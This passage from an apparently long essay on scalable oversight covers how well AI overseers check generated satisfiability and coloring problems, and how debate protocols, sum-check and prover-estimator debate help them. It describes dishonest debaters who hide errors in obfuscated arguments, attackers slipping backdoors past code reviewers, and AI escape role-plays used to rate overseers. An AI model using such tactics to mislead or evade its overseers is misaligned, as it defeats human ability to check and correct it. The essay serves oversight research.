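Like the skimmer, the weaker models accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. GPT-5 did best in the original test, with a balanced score of 85.8 out of 100. Using the same prompt, Wang and colleagues got 85.3 from the newer GPT-5.4, which was no improvement. They also found that three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with a moderator combining their judgments, outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 at 8% to 16% of its cost. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

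GPT-5 was slightly more accurate at judging whole proofs (89.7%) than single steps (86.5%), averaged over right and wrong items. The experts' grading method may partly explain this. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a faulty proof often contained several wrong steps, and an overseer needed to catch only one to reject the proof.

Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each grade its own solutions. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, and that an overseer may not need to be as strong as the solver.

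This test is easy to pass, however. If a model writes 60% of its steps correctly and then accepts every one, it also grades 60% correctly. Its grading accuracy exceeds its solving rate as soon as it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore pass while accepting more than half of all wrong steps. The result shows that the models could find some of their own mistakes, but not that they could find enough to be trusted as overseers.

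More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's balanced score on this task from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote among many quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought almost no improvement. An overseer's error curve therefore needs a stated effort level, as a solver's does.

### Human checkers

Surveys of human checkers have mostly measured confidence. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who believed all AI-generated results for difficult problems were correct rose from 16% in the first round to 36% in the third. Each round had at most 32 respondents. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that all participants who consulted ChatGPT on one problem believed its answer, and 91% said they could prove it was correct. Neither figure measures how many wrong answers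 people would accept.

A generator could supply those wrong answers, but people would take a long time to check them. At two seconds per look-up, fully checking an assignment for an 854-clause formula could take 85 minutes. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading the steps in Hard2Verify, or about 16 minutes per step including reviews, even though they had official solutions to consult. Experiments with people will therefore be small. If someone judges 50 wrong answers and accepts none, the true rate at which they accept wrong answers could still be as high as 6%.

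A time limit would make such an experiment more practical and realistic. A person with ten minutes for each formula would have to skim the larger ones, so F should rise with size as it does for the skimmer. The tester could then find the size at which a given checking time is no longer enough.

### The ten-line program

A serious objection to testing overseers on satisfying assignments and colorings is that a program can check them, so nobody needs to check them by reading. For a coloring, the program goes through the graph's edges one at a time and rejects the coloring if any edge joins two nodes of the same color. In the version that Srivastava and colleagues published, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. An overseer who runs such a program has T = 100% and F = 0% on any graph that fits in the computer's memory.

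The objection is correct for problems with witnesses. A model that misjudges a coloring has read carelessly or failed to write a simple program, and it has not reached a limit on what an overseer could check. Its error curve still measures how reliably it reads long material, which is useful because many real answers come with no program to check them. But the point where its accuracy collapses applies only to working without code, so testers should measure overseers both with and without code.

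The short program also covers less than it seems to. The final test in Srivastava and colleagues' checker is whether the coloring uses more colors than necessary. That test needs the smallest possible number of colors, which is NP-hard to compute.

Claims that lack a short certificate, such as "no solution exists" or "this is the best possible", therefore answer the objection better. Zhang and colleagues' test of UNSAT detection comes close to this form, because an overseer given only the verdict has to solve the formula again. The test used 70 instances at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables. A classical solver can settle formulas of that size very quickly, however, so an overseer who can run code would still succeed.

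Testing an overseer who has a solver requires instances that are too large to solve but whose answers the experimenter knows from how they were built. One possible design uses five-coloring. By the first-moment bound, an ordinary random graph with 1,000 nodes and 15 neighbors per node has a five-coloring with probability below 10^-24. The experimenter can also plant a five-coloring in a graph of the same size and density, and recovering it from a large graph becomes easy only at 16 neighbors per node. The claim "five colors are not enough" is then almost certainly true for the ordinary graphs and false for the planted ones.

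Even this design leaks some information. A planted graph has about 6% fewer triangles than the other kind, because a triangle's three corners must all have different colors. A program that only counts triangles could tell the two kinds apart about 77% of the time. Tseitin formulas leak more obviously, through their parity requirements. The information the experimenter uses to know the answer may also help an overseer who knows how the generator works.

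A second problem is that if nobody can solve such instances, no honest solver can know whether its claim is right, so the experimenter has to supply the claims. The test then measures whether unsupported claims fool an overseer, not how well the overseer judges a stronger solver's real work or how much help, such as a debate between models, would improve its judgment.

### Code, research and essays

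Checking programs are also harder to write when the task isn't a formal puzzle. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, including fixing software and handling customer requests, and asked them to write a program for each task that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The researchers then tested the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions.

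The best overall model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that accepted 67% of valid solutions and 5% of invalid ones. Across the 19 models, acceptance rates ranged from 21% to 70% for valid solutions and from 4% to 21% for invalid ones. On software tasks, the average acceptance rate for valid solutions was only 40%. Most false rejections that Yin and colleagues analyzed came from programs that rejected every solution, often because the model had assumed something the task didn't require. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless look-up out of its list of permitted operations, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions.

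More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score. The models often tested their programs on solutions that relied on the same mistaken assumptions, or never confirmed that any valid solution passed. For these tasks, the hard part of checking is working out exactly what the instructions allow. This step isn't needed for a generated formula, which already specifies completely what counts as a solution.

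Real tasks can also lack a reliable answer key. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because the official checkers were faulty. For 35 of those 45, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

In research, there may be no answer key. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes three runs in which models searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem and other models checked the results. With a single checker, the system would have announced a solution three times, but it required unanimous approval and announced none. There were only 12 checks, and no expert determined whether the three approvals were mistaken.

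Essays differ even more from generated puzzles. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three reasons why a model may be better at checking answers than producing them. In computational tasks such as satisfiability, a solution can be much easier to check than to find. In factual tasks, recognizing the right answer is easier than recalling it. In aesthetic tasks, a model may recognize good writing that it can't match, but there is no objective measure of quality to grade against. An essay can involve all three.

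Results from one kind of task are poor evidence about other kinds. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results more on satisfiability, Sudoku and school mathematics than on questions of fact, where an overseer needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Davidson and colleagues found a failure on facts that testing with longer formulas would not reveal. After they trained models to replace an old fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer when asked but often accepted both the old and new answers when checking.

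The acceptance arithmetic and the need to measure both rates apply to essays, research and code as well as puzzles. The formula sizes at which an overseer fails do not transfer to those other tasks. To predict failures on code, a tester could give the same overseers generated puzzles and a set of coding tasks with carefully audited answers, then check whether the overseers that fail early on the puzzles also fail early on the coding tasks.

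## Debate and interactive proofs as aids to the overseer

An overseer who receives only the verdict "UNSAT" could get help from a second model that looks for a mistake. If the formula has a solution, the second model can refute the claim by producing that solution, which the overseer can check in one pass through the clauses. Papers on this kind of oversight usually call the model that makes the claim Alice and the model that objects Bob.

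A single exchange settles the question if Bob finds a solution. If Bob finds none, the value of that silence depends on how good Bob is at searching. Suppose half of all formulas are SAT, Alice calls every one of them UNSAT, and Bob finds a solution for a fraction h of the SAT ones. When Bob is silent, the formula really is UNSAT with probability

$$\frac{1}{2-h}.$$

This is 99% if Bob finds 99% of the solutions that exist, 67% if he finds half, and 53% if he finds a tenth. Near the hardness peak, or with a well-hidden planted solution, h may be close to zero, and Bob's silence is then almost no evidence that the formula has no solution. A tester can measure h by giving Bob formulas with known solutions, but the result holds only for formulas of the same kind and if Bob is trying.

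### Taking turns on a quantified formula

Some claims need more than one exchange. An example is the claim that there is a value of a such that, for every value of b, some value of c satisfies all three of the clauses "a or b", "not b, or c" and "b, or not c". Alice argues for the claim and chooses a and c, while Bob chooses b. Alice can always win by setting a to true and then, after Bob chooses b, setting c to the same value as b.

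If Bob chooses last instead, Alice has to fix c before she knows b. Bob then picks the opposite value, so one of the last two clauses fails. The answer changes from yes to no, even though the clauses are the same. In both versions, the overseer only has to check three clauses once the players have chosen.

A generator of quantified formulas therefore has a setting that ordinary satisfiability lacks, the number of times the choice passes from one player to the other. With more alternations, a player has to look further ahead, but the final check takes no longer. The usual method of generating random clauses has to change, because if half of the variables belong to Bob, about one clause in eight contains only his variables, and he can violate it whatever Alice does. Fewer than two in a million formulas with 100 clauses would have no such clause, so the generator has to limit how many of Bob's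 variables go into each clause.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through games in which two models argue and a person decides who wins. They compared the person to a polynomial-time judge. Without debate, such a judge can decide the problems in P. If one model supplies a solution to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP, and each further turn adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. With polynomially many turns and optimal play, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

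The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be converted into a quantified Boolean formula of polynomial length. The players take turns choosing values for the variables, and the judge checks whether those values make the formula true. With 40 variables, about a trillion games are possible, but the judge sees only one. That game is good evidence because a perfect player on the correct side always wins.

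In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the input size. They consider a computation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads that gate's position, its two inputs and its output, which comes to 33 bits for a billion gates.

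Both results assume players with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call theirs an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. In their only experiment, which was much simpler, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a classifier that received no other input. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

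### Counting solutions without an opponent

Debate can also settle how many solutions a formula has. Suppose Alice says there are 40, of which 25 have the first variable true and 15 have it false. If the total is wrong, at least one part is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that part by the next variable, and they repeat this until a single assignment remains, which the overseer checks. Irving and colleagues describe the same halving method for counting prime numbers.

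The difficulty is that Bob has to know which part is wrong. The sum-check protocol replaces him with random numbers. Take a formula with three variables, x, y and z, and the clauses "x or y" and "not y, or z". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

$$P(x,y,z) = (x + y - xy)(1 - y + yz)$$

equals 1 when both clauses hold and 0 otherwise, so adding it up over all eight assignments gives the number of solutions, which is four.

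In the first round, Alice adds up P over the four combinations of y and z but leaves x open. The result is

$$s(x) = x + x + 0 + 1 = 2x + 1.$$

The overseer checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 3 = 4, as Alice claimed. The overseer then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5, and asks Alice to show that the sum over y and z with x = 5 is s(5) = 11. (All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, so numbers wrap around after 100.)

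Suppose Alice had claimed five solutions instead. She would need a different line, such as 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. At x = 5 that line gives 16, while the true sum is 11, so she now has another false claim to defend. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the probability that the random number leaves her with a true claim is at most 1 in 101.

Two more rounds replace y and z with random numbers in the same way. The overseer then calculates P at the three random numbers and compares the result with Alice's last claim. The round for y uses a parabola because y appears in both clauses, and a false parabola can meet the true one at up to two points. Alice's total chance of having a false count accepted is therefore at most 4 in 101, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

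A formula is UNSAT when its count of satisfying assignments is zero, so this method can prove a formula UNSAT without a refutation or an opponent. For a random 3-SAT formula with 30 variables and 128 clauses, a prime just above 2^30 keeps the chance of error below one in two million. The protocol makes the overseer's work easy, but Alice still has to do work as hard as counting. In this example she has to add up more than 500 million assignments in the first round alone, and with 200 variables she would have to add up about 10^60.

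More elaborate versions cover all of PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992, but they don't carry over to tasks that depend on human judgment. The overseer had to work out P at x = 5, which is possible only because the formula can be written as an expression. A person can decide whether a statement is true or false, but no question we could ask them corresponds to x = 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false when the computation relies on judgments that the checker can only request one at a time. They use competing models instead.

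### Obfuscated arguments

Debate has its own difficulty when Bob's abilities are limited. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe 2020 experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument that contained a fatal error neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

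Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She picks a number X and splits her claim in two, saying that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. Bob can run a fast test to prove that factors exist, but he can't tell which half of the claim is wrong without knowing something about where they are. Alice can keep dividing the range, and Bob has to guess each time.

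A planted formula gives the same problem in a form that a tester can adjust. Suppose the formula has exactly one solution, and Alice claims that it has none. She splits the claim into 1,048,576 cases, one for each way of assigning values to 20 variables. Only one case is false. Even if Bob knows that the generator planted a solution, he can't identify the false case unless he learns something about that solution, and a random guess succeeds about once in a million debates. The tester knows which case is false and can make it easier or harder to find by changing how the generator hides the solution.

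But honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Alice may have a correct argument with a million steps, while Bob says one is probably wrong but he can't tell which. Any step the overseer checks will be correct if Alice is honest and almost certainly correct if she isn't. In the physics debates, honest arguments already had around 30 parts when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a part to side with the honest debater.

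Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a debate, since the honest side could point out that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They had no such answer for the physics arguments. They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search, or if it would fail only with many errors.

### Two ways around the problem

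Doubly-efficient debate (2023) deals with arguments short enough to write out. Alice writes the complete argument, Bob points to one step, and the overseer judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a patient enough person could check the whole argument, that its length is polynomial in the size of the problem, and that the models can predict human judgments accurately. They prove that the honest side can then win with polynomial work even if the other side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

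When human judgment is uncertain, the number depends on how much the final answer can change if each judgment shifts slightly. In one of their examples, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and predicts that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, several raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her prediction.

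For formulas, this would greatly improve the checking of long proofs. An overseer who only samples the lines will probably miss a single bad one, but Bob can read them all and point it out. Someone still has to write the proof, though, and resolution refutations of random UNSAT formulas are exponentially long, so the guarantee doesn't cover them unless Alice has a much shorter kind of proof. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the same concern about AI reasoning in general, that a model's own computation may be short while the version people can judge is too long to produce.

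*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role so that the debaters don't have to write everything out. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a person judges the final part. Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

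If one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each part a 10% chance of being false instead of having to find the error. Alice can't gain much from this, because the part she picks is probably true, and in that case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points.

The proof that honest Alice can win assumes that she knows the answer to every part and that her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, Alice might argue that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

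Bob's guarantee doesn't depend on stability. On average over many questions, he can beat a dishonest Alice with only somewhat more computation than she uses, as long as each split has few parts. An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument may lose, so the method can reject true claims. An error in an earlier definition of stability affected the main theorem, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects it.

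*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice says which parts are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a part at random using calculated probabilities. If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a study she lied about. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, one false report could change the result, and he might have to check all 50. The new protocol works on each question instead of only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both players whatever the other does.

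An UNSAT claim split into cases is as unstable as an argument can be, because every case has to be UNSAT and a single error overturns the conclusion. Splitting on one variable gives ρ = 2, and the number of debates needed to catch a lie grows roughly as $\rho^d$ for d rounds of splitting. For 20 variables that is $2^{20}$, the same as the number of cases, so the overseer saves no work compared with checking them all.

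Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this rate if it treats human judgment as a black box. That limit doesn't apply to formulas, because the overseer can read the clauses and use their structure, as sum-check does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise treat mathematical claims separately, suggesting machine-checked proofs for them and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

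### Measuring oversight by the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of the players instead of the difficulty of the problem. They had language models play games between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to escape oversight. From the results they gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

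$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once more ability no longer helps. To test this, they used a version of Nim in which two players count upward, adding between 1 and 4 each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played against one another. The models' ratings roughly followed the expected curve and leveled off among those that had found the best strategy, though weaker models fit the curve less well.

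The best strategy is to say 1, 6, 11 and 16. Whatever the opponent adds, the player can make the two moves total five and reach the next number on the list. A tester can change the target or the largest step to get new versions, but this is a poor way to make the game harder, because a model that knows the rule can play to 2,001 as easily as to 21. Quantified formulas have no known general shortcut of this kind.

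Engels and colleagues fitted similar lines to four games that resemble real oversight. They used these to estimate how well a chain of models could oversee a much stronger one, with each model checking a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next overseer. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so its success rate is the product of the rates for the steps. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general Elo, they got these estimates:

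| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is a very weak result, because a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the four figures don't support a ranking of oversight methods, even though debate's is far higher than the rest. All four are also extrapolated from fitted lines, on the assumption that ratings keep rising at the same rate and that the steps in the chain are independent.

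The slopes of the lines are more informative. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than Guards did, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. They were no more likely to get a working backdoor past the Guard.

### Experiments on generated problems

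Few published experiments run debate on generated problems while varying their difficulty. Most use fixed sets of questions. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), for example, takes school mathematics problems and has a model write plausible wrong answers to them. Engels and colleagues included PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated logic questions, but varied the strength of the models rather than the difficulty of the questions. Hammond and Adam-Day came closer with the training experiments in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). They trained neural networks as provers and verifiers on a toy version of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. They also trained language models to check code.

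Results on fixed questions are mixed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak judges on expert-level exam questions where two stronger models disagreed. The judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1% of the time when the models could change their positions and work together to find the point they disagreed on. The test assumed broadly honest models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model tried to mislead the judges.

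A transcript in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) shows debate working as intended. A judge had accepted a faulty program after tracing the sample inputs. A critic then gave a specific reason why the program must fail, which was easier for the judge to check than whether the whole program was correct. The judge constructed a new input, traced it and rejected the program.

The theory suggests an experiment to show when this kind of help stops working. A tester generates SAT and UNSAT instances that look alike, and Alice claims that all of them are UNSAT. The overseer judges each claim under three conditions: alone, with Bob's help, and with help from a Bob whom the tester has secretly given the planted solution. The overseer's accuracy with the informed Bob shows how well the overseer can use a good objection. The difference in accuracy between the two Bobs shows how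 much the method loses because errors are hard to find. To separate these effects, the tester should keep the number of variables and clauses fixed and change only how well the generator hides the solution. If Bob can run a solver, the instances must also be too hard for the solver.

What the overseer does when Bob is silent matters a great deal. Suppose an overseer working alone accepts 40% of false UNSAT claims. With Bob's help, the false acceptance rate would be:

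| Bob finds an existing solution | Overseer ignores Bob's silence | Overseer accepts whenever Bob is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.4% | 1% |
| 90% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 90% |

An overseer who takes Bob's silence to mean that no solution exists does worse than one with no help if Bob finds fewer than 60% of the solutions. Instances near the hardness peak could therefore make debate harmful, even if Bob is honest and the overseer never misreads a solution.

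Quantified formulas would allow a similar test of longer debates. With 30 variables there are about a billion ways to play, few enough for a program to work out which side should win and to play either side perfectly. The tester could keep the formula's size fixed, increase the number of alternations, and record how often the right side wins. To find out whether wrong results come from Alice, Bob or the judge, the tester could replace one player at a time with the perfect program, and the judge with a program that checks the clauses.
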